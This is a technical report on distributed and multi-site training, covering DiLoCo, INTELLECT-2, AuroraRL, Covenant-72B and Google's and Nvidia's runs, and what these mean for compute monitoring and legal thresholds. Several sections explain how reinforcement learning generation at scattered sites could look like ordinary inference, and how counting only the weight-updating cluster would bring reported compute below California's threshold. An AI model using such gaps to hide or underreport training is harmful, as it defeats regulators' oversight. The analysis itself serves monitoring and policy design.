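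The original DiLoCo experiment gives a rough measure of how much extra copies help when they all learn the same kind of material. Eight copies achieved about 80% of the perplexity improvement that a single copy got from the same total amount of work, and going from 8 copies to 64 added very little. These copies synchronised 128 times, so copies that merge only once would probably gain less.

All of these methods also need a good starting model. Developers used to have to train one in a large joint run at the start of the project. They can now download a strong open-weight model instead, which makes the later, more loosely connected stages matter more.

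### How reinforcement learning divides the work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, software or another model scores the attempts, and the developer changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely. A widely used method called GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same problem. In its simplest form:

advantage = score − average score of the group

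Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average score is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, which is +0.75 for correct attempts and −0.25 for wrong ones. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

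The attempts don't depend on each other, so thousands of machines can work on them without communicating with one another. Each machine needs the current weights and a list of problems, and it sends back text. One round of INTELLECT-2, a project described below, collected 4,096 attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, that is about 41 million tokens, or roughly 160 megabytes, while the model's weights took up 62 gigabytes. Almost all of the traffic therefore consists of weights sent from the machines that update them to the machines that use them.

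Generating attempts also takes less memory than training. Sani and colleagues estimate that training with AdamW takes about 18 bytes per parameter, while running a model at 16 bits takes 2 bytes plus some working space. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is about 576 gigabytes for training and 64 gigabytes, plus working space, for running.

Sending out new weights takes time, so developers let the machines keep working with old ones. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the attempts often come from a version of the model two to five updates behind, according to Epoch AI. An attempt by a slightly older model is still a valid example of success or failure. But if the versions differ too much, the update corrects behavior the current model no longer shows, and training can become unstable.

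Generation accounts for most of the work, even though producing a token takes only about a third as many operations as training on it. A model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each one, so it spends much of its time waiting. Developers also discard groups of answers with zero advantage, so they generate far more text than they train on.

### INTELLECT-2

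Prime Intellect tested this division of labour in public. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) describes two weeks of reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Volunteers around the world could contribute their own machines, and Epoch AI puts the total at more than 800.

1. A central cluster run by Prime Intellect updated the weights and passed each new version to a set of relay servers.
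2. Volunteers' machines downloaded the weights, generated 16 answers to each mathematics or coding problem, and scored them.
3. Trusted machines checked samples of the submitted work.
4. The central cluster trained on the approved answers while the volunteers generated the next batch.

The third step was necessary because a volunteer could save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short. Each machine therefore recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A checker could recompute these fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the volunteer produced the text, because it could process a finished answer all at once. A fixed formula chose the problems, so volunteers could not pick easy ones.

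Sending 62 gigabytes of weights to all the machines took about 14 minutes, at roughly 590 Mbps. In the shorter of the two main experiments, enough checked answers for the next update were ready about 22 minutes later. The central cluster's own step also took about 22 minutes, so its chips rarely sat idle. Generation used about 4.5 times as much computation as training, so about 82% of the computation took place outside the central cluster.

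It is much less clear that the model got better. The table gives the developers' own scores in percent.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gain of 2.2 points is less than one question, too small to mean much. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine smaller models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores on tests like this had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

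Other researchers doubt that INTELLECT-2 improved at all. Harmon and colleagues suspect that it stayed largely the same as its base model, and Kryś and colleagues note benchmark results in which it seemed to do worse. The model also failed to learn one of its two goals, keeping its reasoning to a requested length.

The scattered machines may not explain INTELLECT-2's lack of broad gains. Jaghouar and colleagues say QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for such gains. They also found it harder to keep stable than a similar model without that history. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most attempts to improve small reasoning models with reinforcement learning brought no significant gain, even though those attempts didn't involve volunteer networks. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the logistics work, but it provides little evidence of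 how much a model can learn this way.

### Sending only the weights that changed

INTELLECT-2 sent the full model after every round. Several systems from 2026 send much less, because reinforcement learning changes very few weights in a way the generating machines can detect.

The reason has to do with rounding. Developers use a learning rate of around 0.000001 in this stage, about a hundredth of the rate in pre-training, and a single update moves a weight by roughly that much. The generating machines usually run the model in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can only represent values about 0.00012 apart near 0.02. A weight of that size has to move in the same direction for about 60 updates before its rounded value changes. The training cluster keeps a more precise copy, where the small changes accumulate until they are large enough to change the rounded value.

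Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for *AuroraRL*, a system that trains across ordinary network links. A single update changed 0.96% of the rounded weights in an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.85% in a 72-billion-parameter model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, sending only the new values and their positions made each transfer 79 times smaller. The receiver ends up with exactly the same 16-bit weights as if it had downloaded the whole model, so the compression does not harm training. SparseLoCo's compression, by contrast, leaves out changes that the other replicas would have used.

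The researchers tested models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters on machines in up to four regions of the world. Training came within 8.91% of the speed of an ideal system in a single data centre and was 2.4 to 9.5 times faster than training that sent the full weights over the same links.

Commercial developers use the same approach with much larger models. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describes training a model with 1.04 trillion parameters in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). After each step, the training cluster uploaded the compressed changes to ordinary cloud storage. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them, rebuilt the weights and generated new attempts, without a direct connection to the training cluster. The job used GPUs in three regions, and ordinary processors in four regions ran the simulated programming projects on which the model practised.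 Some of these services failed during the run, but training continued.

Cursor says each set of changes is "a handful of gigabytes". The table assumes 5 gigabytes and weights stored at 16 bits.

| System | Complete model | Sent per update | Time for complete model at 1 Gbps | Time for what was sent at 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 62 GB | 62 GB | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| AuroraRL, 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 0.2 GB | 128 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
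| Composer 2 | 2,080 GB | about 5 GB | 4.6 hours | 40 seconds |

If INTELLECT-2 had compressed its updates as well as AuroraRL did, a 60 Mbps household connection could have received each one in under two minutes, compared with more than two hours for the full weights.

The reduction in data is smaller when a system also periodically sends the complete model so that new or restarted machines can catch up. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports sending about 94% less data over 50 steps, a reduction of about 17 times. Fireworks AI sells this service and ran the generating machines for Cursor. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a lossless reduction of about 100 times, and *NeMo-DCR* (2026) applies the technique to models with about a trillion parameters.

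In all these systems, one cluster still makes all the changes to the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) proposes a lossless method for updating the generating machines, and a second method, PULSELoCo, that would let more than one site change the weights. PULSELoCo combines the same idea as the first method with an outer loop like DiLoCo's.

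Composer 2 improved far more than INTELLECT-2 did. Its base model, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 36.0% on Cursor's own programming test and 47.3% on the public test Terminal-Bench. Composer 2 scored 61.3% and 61.7%. Part of the gain came from further pre-training on code before the reinforcement learning. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that generating attempts on several continents prevents a model from learning.

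### Computation that a search for pre-training would miss

How much this matters for monitoring depends on how much of a frontier model's training is reinforcement learning. Leading developers seldom publish that figure, and the best-known public statements, from 2025, differ widely. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3.2 put the budget for all training after pre-training at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. xAI said it used about as much computation for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. Neither figure shows how developers divided their computation in late 2026.

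The two statements still give a rough range. Suppose generation takes 82% of the computation in reinforcement learning, as it did for INTELLECT-2. If reinforcement learning uses a tenth as much computation as pre-training, about 7% of all training computation could take place at scattered sites that only run the model. If it uses as much as pre-training, the share rises to about 41%.

The machines that generate attempts in reinforcement learning do much the same work as machines that answer customers' questions. Software that identifies training by its pattern of power use and network traffic would probably classify that work as ordinary use of a finished model. To learn the machines' purpose, an inspector would have to ask where the attempts were sent and how often new weights arrived.

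The cluster that updates the weights still does recognisable training, but it can be much smaller than the whole operation. Suppose a reinforcement learning run used 29,000 H100s for 100 days, enough for 10^26 FLOP. If it divided its chips between updating weights and generating text as INTELLECT-2 did, only about 5,300 would be in the updating cluster. The other 24,000 or so could generate text elsewhere, and the run would probably need more of them, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train. A cloud provider that rented out only the 5,300 could easily underestimate the size of the run.

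The same gap affects compute thresholds. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count reinforcement learning, but a developer that included only the computation that updates the weights would report the 10^26 FLOP run as 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the European Union's threshold but well below California's. Regulators can avoid this by stating that the computation used to generate attempts for training counts towards the total.

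Composer 2 poses a different problem because Cursor started from a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI had already trained and published. A monitor looking for pre-training would have found it at Moonshot AI, but could have learned nothing there about what Cursor later did with the weights. To follow the development of such a model, officials would also need to watch for large reinforcement learning runs at companies that have never pre-trained a frontier model. Limiting data flow between clusters would be a weak tool for this, since the limit would have to be low enough to block updates of only a few gigabytes each.

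## Completed multi-site runs and their distance from the frontier

Many of the results so far come from small models or simulated networks, but several developers have trained models across distant sites, some over ordinary internet connections and others over links between professional data centres. The table lists five public examples. The FLOP figures are estimates (6 × parameters × tokens), and a dash marks a figure the developers did not report.

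| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Consilience 40B (2025) | Covenant-72B (2026) | Google's run (2026) | Nvidia's test (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Internet | Internet | Internet | Between data centres | Between data centres |
| Sites | Up to 14 machines | – | Up to 20 participants at a time | Four US regions | Two, about 1,000 km apart |
| Chips | Up to 112 H100s | – | At least 8 B200s per participant | – | 3,072 |
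| Link speed | About 0.3 Gbps (implied) | – | 0.5 Gbps down, 0.11 Gbps up (stated limits) | 2–5 Gbps | – |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 12 billion | 340 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | – | – |
| FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | – | – |
| Quality against a model trained in one place | 3.6 points below LLaMA-2-7B | 12.3 points below LLaMA-2-7B | 0.3 above K2, 1.8 below LLaMA-2-70B | – | – |

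The quality figures are differences in average accuracy over seven standard tests, calculated from scores that Lidin and colleagues published with Covenant-72B. Meta released the two LLaMA-2 models with open weights in 2023. K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model from the open research project LLM360 and is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo with H = 100 and 8-bit updates. The company approved each contributor, and machines could join or leave during the run. The replicas trained for about 38 minutes, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were training about 82% of the time. Sending 10 billion 8-bit numbers and receiving the combined result in 8.3 minutes requires about 0.3 Gbps, the link speed in the table.

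LLaMA-2-7B is the closer of the two LLaMA-2 models to INTELLECT-1 in size, and Meta trained it with about 40% more computation than INTELLECT-1 used. INTELLECT-1 scored within a point of LLaMA-2-7B on two of the seven tests but 9 points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Consilience is trained with DeMo, which exchanges small messages after every training step. Its developers had used nearly five times as much computation as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1, yet Consilience scored lower on all seven tests. Its MMLU score of 24.2% is about the score expected from guessing.

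This poor result is weak evidence against DeMo. Lidin and colleagues describe Consilience as an ongoing project and tested a model from its first run. The training data also included other languages and code, which these tests barely measure. Without a version trained on the same data in one place, nobody can tell how much of the poor result came from the communication method.

### How Covenant-72B worked

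The company Covenant AI and researchers at the Canadian institute Mila published Covenant-72B in March 2026. It was then the largest training run of its kind over the internet, in both parameters and computation. The much smaller Pluralis-8B followed in July and took about an eighteenth as much computation.

Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. These equal about 18 H100s in theoretical speed, so a single participant would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's treaty draft. Twenty participants with the minimum hardware would have about 360 H100-equivalents in total.

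Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. They earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for work on AI.

Paying participants in a run that anyone can join gives them an incentive to cheat, for example by copying someone else's update. A program called the validator therefore scored the updates in each round.

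1. It ran quick checks, such as whether a participant was still in step with the shared model.
2. For a sample of participants, it measured the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying the participant's update.
3. It repeated the measurement on text that the participant had not been assigned. An update that helped more with this text than with the assigned text got a negative score, because the participant had probably not done the assigned work.
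4. It combined the results with each participant's past record and selected up to 20 updates.

The system then scaled the selected updates to similar sizes so that no single participant could dominate the average. Participants exchanged updates through storage they rented from the cloud company Cloudflare and did not connect to each other directly. No single party owned all the chips, but the run depended on a validator and a commercial storage service. It does not meet Kryś and colleagues' strict definition of decentralised training, which excludes any central coordinator.

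Fewer participants joined than planned. To reach their target number of tokens, the researchers had to pause the planned decline in the learning rate for 13,500 steps. Later, after about 110,000 steps, progress began to stall, and they reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 to restart it.

The published settings also allow an estimate of how long the run took and how efficiently it used the chips. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round. At 16.9 participants, the main phase needed about 5,500 rounds of just over 21 minutes, or about 80 days. Each participant performed about 5.1 × 10^18 operations in each 20-minute training period, roughly 24% of the theoretical maximum for eight B200s. Lidin and colleagues report that the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, but that figure accounts only for time lost to communication. A well-run data centre uses its chips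 much more efficiently, and Nvidia reached about 50% of the theoretical maximum in its test.

### A comparison with too many differences

The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
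| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (applying science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Estimated training FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |

On these scores, Covenant-72B is about as good as K2, which took slightly more computation to train, and a little worse than LLaMA-2-70B, which took nearly twice as much. Taken at face value, this would mean that training over the internet barely reduced the model's quality.

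Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. The models differ in their data, tokenisers (the programs that divide text into tokens), training recipes and number of training tokens. Data is probably the most important difference. Covenant-72B was trained mainly on DCLM, a collection of filtered web text that did not exist when Meta trained LLaMA-2. Its training ended with 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics. Better data can raise scores without extra computation, so it could hide a drop in performance caused by infrequent communication.

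The researchers suspect that differences in data and training recipes, rather than the network, explain why Covenant-72B did worse on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande. They may be right, but those differences could also explain why it did better on MMLU.

Settling the matter would require training the same model on the same data in one place, which would take another 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The closest existing test is Sarfi and colleagues' comparison of 2-billion-parameter models, in which SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training. Lidin and colleagues also mention small experiments on identical data in which their method beat ordinary training on MMLU and the two ARC tests.

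The results rule out a serious failure at 72 billion parameters, but not a penalty equal to, say, a quarter of the computation, which a well-funded developer could easily afford.

Covenant-72B also remained capable after fine-tuning, unlike the small nanochat model, whose MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. Covenant-72B's chat version scored 67.4% on MMLU, close to K2's 67.9%. It scored higher than K2's chat version on a difficult mathematics test (26.3% against 19.1%) but much lower on school-level word problems (63.9% against 79.0%) and on a collection of hard reasoning tasks (55.0% against 69.8%). Again, the models had different fine-tuning data.

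### The 70 seconds that don't add up

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, assuming no participant exceeded 500 Mbps for downloads or 110 Mbps for uploads. Given the size of the messages, communication would probably take much longer at those speeds.

- Each message is about 2 gigabytes, or 15.8 billion bits.
- Uploading one message at 110 Mbps takes about 143 seconds.
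- Downloading 19 messages from the other participants at 500 Mbps takes about 600 seconds, or 10 minutes.

The upload alone takes twice as long as the reported total of 70 seconds. Finishing in that time would require about 225 Mbps for uploads and 4.3 Gbps for downloads, with both running at once. With the average number of participants instead of the maximum, the downloads would still take a little over 8 minutes.

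A smaller run cited for comparison has the same problem. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 15 participants under the same speed limits, and its reported communication time was 12 seconds. If its messages were compressed as much as Covenant-72B's, the downloads alone would take about 50 seconds.

The paper's description of the communication phase does not explain the difference. The bandwidth limits may have applied to each chip rather than each participant. Eight chips could then download at 4 Gbps in total, and 19 messages would arrive in about 75 seconds, close to the reported figure. Some transfers may also have overlapped with training. Both explanations are guesses, because the paper states the limits per node and does not describe training as continuing during the exchange.

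The answer shows how ordinary the connections were. If participants had 500 Mbps and stopped training during transfers, each round would have included more than 12 minutes of communication, and the chips would have worked about 62% of the time. If the 70-second figure is correct, at least some participants probably had connections of several gigabits per second, which are common in data centres and rare in homes. The run produced a trained model either way, but it is better evidence for training across rented servers than over household connections.

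### Google's run across four regions

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used a low-communication method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over its own links with 2 to 5 Gbps of bandwidth. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation methods. According to the paper, existing internet connections between data centres can provide this bandwidth without new network construction.

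Google did not need to lay fibre to train a 12-billion-parameter model across sites, although Heim and Pilz argue that a developer who linked many sites would have to. A larger model would need more bandwidth, but perhaps not enough to require new fibre. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes experiments in which each learner exchanged one twenty-fourth of the model after every step. For a 671-billion-parameter model, that is 28 billion numbers. At 16 bits per number and DeepSeek's pace of one step every 20 seconds, a site would need about 22 Gbps in each direction. A company can rent that much capacity between data centres.

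Douillard's announcement also contains more dramatic figures, but some of them come from simulation.

| Measurement | Ordinary data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth for eight data centres | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | Simulated |
| Useful work despite frequent hardware failures | 27% | 88% | Simulated |
| Average accuracy on benchmarks | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real training |

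The 27% figure is for a system that must stop when chips break. A system that can continue without them reached 58% in the same simulation, so the advantage over it is smaller. The real run used several times the simulated bandwidth of 0.84 Gbps, though it trained a larger model across fewer sites than some of Google's other tests.

The accuracy figures come from real models in the Gemma 4 family, but Douillard does not give a separate score for the model trained across four regions. The controlled comparisons cover models of up to 9 billion parameters, and in them Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners performed about as well as ordinary training. Training each 9-billion-parameter model on 141 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Google's evidence on quality is therefore much better controlled than Covenant-72B's, but it comes from far smaller runs.

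The team also tried adding spare chips for part of a run, as a company might at night when customers use fewer of them. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four learners, at times raising the number to as many as 16, and kept the total computation the same. With the most extra chips, training took 62% of the usual time with Decoupled DiLoCo and 80% with ordinary data parallelism, and the models' scores hardly changed. A large company could use this approach to train one model on idle chips in several regions.

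### Nvidia's test with a 340-billion-parameter model

In *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks*, Nvidia's engineers instead kept the exchange after every step and tried to make it efficient enough for a long-distance link. They trained Nemotron-4 340B first on 3,072 chips in one Chicago data centre, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back.

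The chips at each site first combined their gradients. The sites then exchanged only the combined results, so the long link between them did not have to carry a separate gradient from every replica. The software also divided the data into chunks and sent them while the chips were still computing. Training at two sites ran at more than 96% of the speed of training at one, and the chips reached 49% of their theoretical speed, compared with 51% at one site.

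Because the two halves still combined their gradients at every step, the method should produce essentially the same model as training in one place. Nvidia measured only speed, and the write-up includes no token count, benchmark scores or link speed. The link must have been fast. Sending 340 billion 16-bit numbers takes 5.4 trillion bits, so if a step lasted 10 seconds, each direction would need about 540 Gbps, more than 100 times the speed of Google's connections.

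The test is therefore evidence that multi-site training can work for companies that can buy a lot of bandwidth, but not that the small or poorly connected sites that monitors worry about could train a model of this size.

### Multi-site training at the frontier developers

The largest companies have trained their main models across several sites for years. *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, collects the public statements about this. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said the company trained Gemini across multiple sites and multiple clusters within them. Each "superpod" of 4,096 Google chips held a replica of the model and exchanged gradients with other superpods, both within and between data centres. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster.

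These systems use a great deal of bandwidth. Google described Gemini's training as synchronous, meaning that replicas waited for each other at every step. Microsoft's Scott Guthrie said in 2025 that the company's network linking AI data centres supported up to 400 terabits per second. That is about 190 times the 2.1 terabits per second that DeepSeek-V3 would need in the baseline calculation, although many jobs share the network.

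The sites can also be fairly close together. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, described three Google sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs, each about 15 miles from the others, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It forecast that the four would form a training cluster of about a gigawatt by 2026. An OpenAI paper on managing power, which Lockwood's page quotes, mentions jobs that occupy most of one data centre, or several data centres on the same electrical grid.

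Companies spread training across sites because power and space are short. Li, Yu, Wu and colleagues at Harvard and Meta (2026) write that putting all the chips for a large pre-training job in one building, or even one region, is increasingly impractical. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join data centres in different regions.

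Developers still use very large, tightly connected clusters, however. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes the network inside OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters, which the companies used for their latest frontier models. The network keeps training jobs running through many network failures and can connect well over 100,000 chips. By comparison, Covenant-72B used about 160 chips if each of its 20 participants supplied the minimum number.

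None of these accounts mentions using DiLoCo or a similar method to train a frontier model. Companies seldom publish such details, so they may use one without disclosing it, and Google has an obvious interest in such methods. But the public record shows companies paying for fast links between large sites.

### How far behind the internet runs are

Frontier developers usually keep their training computation secret, so most figures are outside estimates. In December 2026, Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI implies about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, then the largest known run.

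In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate the computation used to train Claude, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

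| Model or threshold | Training FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 21 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 210 |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | About 1,050 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 9.4 × 10^26 | About 2,000 |

At the pace of the Covenant-72B run, its participants would need about 46 years to perform 10^26 operations. The gap between the run and GPT-6 Astra is ten times larger, a factor of 2,000. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate a 2,000-fold gap represents a little over five years of growth.

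*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure in Kaplan's statement includes reinforcement learning. The figure may or may not also include all the computation for generating attempts, which could make a large difference for the reasons given in the previous section. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26.

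The statement still matters for monitoring because it implies that the frontier is closer to what a smaller operation could assemble. backslashN considers this very bad news for international agreements that would rely on verifying computation. Nesov is less sure, because that depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require.

A project that gathered just under 10^26 FLOP would not necessarily get a model as good as Claude. A developer with better algorithms and data gets a better model from the same computation, and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家. Covenant-72B has a design similar to that of Meta's Llama 3 from 2024, and its test scores are close to those of a model from 2023. Until Anthropic's methods spread, the gap in capability is probably wider than the gap in computation.

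McCandlish concludes that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own can miss highly capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. A training run over the internet would need about 21 times the training compute of Covenant-72B to reach 10^25. Many of the Claude models that Kaplan describes would fall below the threshold in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

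## Whether frontier-scale compute could be gathered in small sites

Low-communication methods change how a developer can use compute, but Kryś and colleagues point out that they do not imply the developer needs less of it. A developer trying to close the 2,000-fold compute gap between Covenant-72B and GPT-6 Astra would still have to obtain the chips.

Epoch AI treats bandwidth and chips as separate problems and is much more optimistic about bandwidth. It starts from INTELLECT-1, which used only DiLoCo and 8-bit updates. Sending a quarter of the entries at 4 bits each would allow a model 8 times as large on the same connections, and continuing to train during transfers would double that to 16 times. Training compute grows with roughly the square of model size, so the larger model would take about 256 times as much compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate omits the data needed to identify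 which entries were sent, which would cancel nearly half of the eightfold saving. Even so, connection speed would not stop an internet run from growing far beyond Covenant-72B.

### What 10,000 replicas might cost

Training across scattered sites also needs more computation to reach the same result. Epoch AI estimates that eight DiLoCo replicas need 1.5 times as much computation as one, and extrapolates from that to 10,000 replicas.

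- Going from 1 replica to 8 takes three doublings.
- If three doublings multiply the cost by 1.5, each one multiplies it by the cube root of 1.5, or about 1.145.
- Going from 1 replica to 10,000 takes about 13.3 doublings.
- 1.145 multiplied by itself 13.3 times is about 6.

The same rule in one line is:

compute needed = compute at one site × replicas^0.195

The table applies it to a training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP), lasting 100 days on H100s at 40% of their theoretical speed.

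| Replicas | Compute needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 146,000 |
| 8 | 1.5× | 219,000 |
| 100 | 2.5× | 358,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.8× | 561,000 |
| 10,000 | 6× | 880,000 |

A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer, but Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A nine-month run with 10,000 replicas would still require about 325,000 H100s.

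Epoch AI calls the sixfold figure naive, and it depends heavily on the figure for eight replicas. If eight replicas needed 1.25 times as much compute instead of 1.5, the same method would give 2.7 times for 10,000 replicas. If they needed twice as much, it would give 21.5. It is also a guess that each doubling of replicas multiplies the compute needed. If each doubling added a fixed amount instead, the result would be 3.2.

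The actual penalty could be less than sixfold because it shrinks as models grow, at least over the sizes researchers have tested, and because SparseLoCo has done slightly better than DiLoCo. One replica can also be split across several sites, so there can be fewer replicas than sites.

It could also be much higher. Controlled comparisons have used at most a few dozen replicas, and the original DiLoCo experiment gained almost nothing by going from 8 to 64. A developer can also divide the work only so finely. DeepSeek-V3's batches held 15,360 sequences, so 10,000 replicas would get about one and a half each per step. Bigger batches would give each replica more to do, but Epoch AI notes that the returns from enlarging a batch diminish sharply past a critical size.

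### When internet runs might catch up

Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs were growing about 5-fold a year, so the gap was narrowing 4-fold a year.

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(internet growth ÷ frontier growth)

Epoch AI's answer was five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. The next table repeats the calculation from December 2026, using Covenant-72B as the largest internet run.

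| Comparison | Gap | Yearly growth, internet and frontier | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | About 2,000 | 20× and 5× | 5.5 | Mid-2031 |
| Grok 4 | About 1,050 | 20× and 5× | 5 | End of 2031 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 2,000 | 20× and 5× | 5.5 | Mid-2032 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with a sixfold penalty | About 12,000 | 20× and 5× | 6.8 | Autumn 2033 |
| GPT-6 Astra, slower internet growth | About 2,000 | 10× and 5× | 11 | End of 2037 |

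Over the past year, the projected date for internet runs to catch up with frontier runs has moved back by up to a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put frontier growth at 5-fold a year in November 2026, but internet runs have grown more slowly than projected. Covenant-72B took only about 1.7 times the computation reported for Consilience, which was on Epoch AI's 2025 list of the largest runs. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run of nearly 6 × 10^24 FLOP by now. One year is a short period for a field with so few large projects, and a single well-funded run could restore the trend, but internet runs will catch up only if they grow faster than frontier runs.

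Internet training runs would reach legal thresholds sooner than they would catch up with the frontier, because the thresholds are fixed. If their compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a year and 10^26 FLOP in just under two. At 5-fold growth, they would take about two years and a little over three, respectively.

### How much hardware a network could gather

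The number of available machines eventually limits this kind of growth. To estimate that limit, Epoch AI looked at the largest past projects that pooled computers and at the world's stock of AI chips.

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. Over 100 days, that rate would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the compute used to train the frontier models of 2023 and 2024. Kryś and colleagues report that reaching this rate took some 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million ordinary processors. About 6,100 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would match it. Kryś and colleagues also warn against applying the figure directly to AI, because training is a very different kind of work. If poor synchronisation cut the network's useful output to a sixth, 100 days would provide about as much compute as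 DeepSeek-V3's training used.

Bitcoin is a better guide to what people will assemble for money. Epoch AI estimated that the network's equipment was worth about $30 billion, by multiplying its computing rate by one mining company's reported building costs. The machines can't train a model because they can do only one calculation, but the same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Thirty billion dollars looks smaller now than it did in 2025. Anthropic alone was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, one developer spends more in a year than the estimated value of all Bitcoin's equipment.

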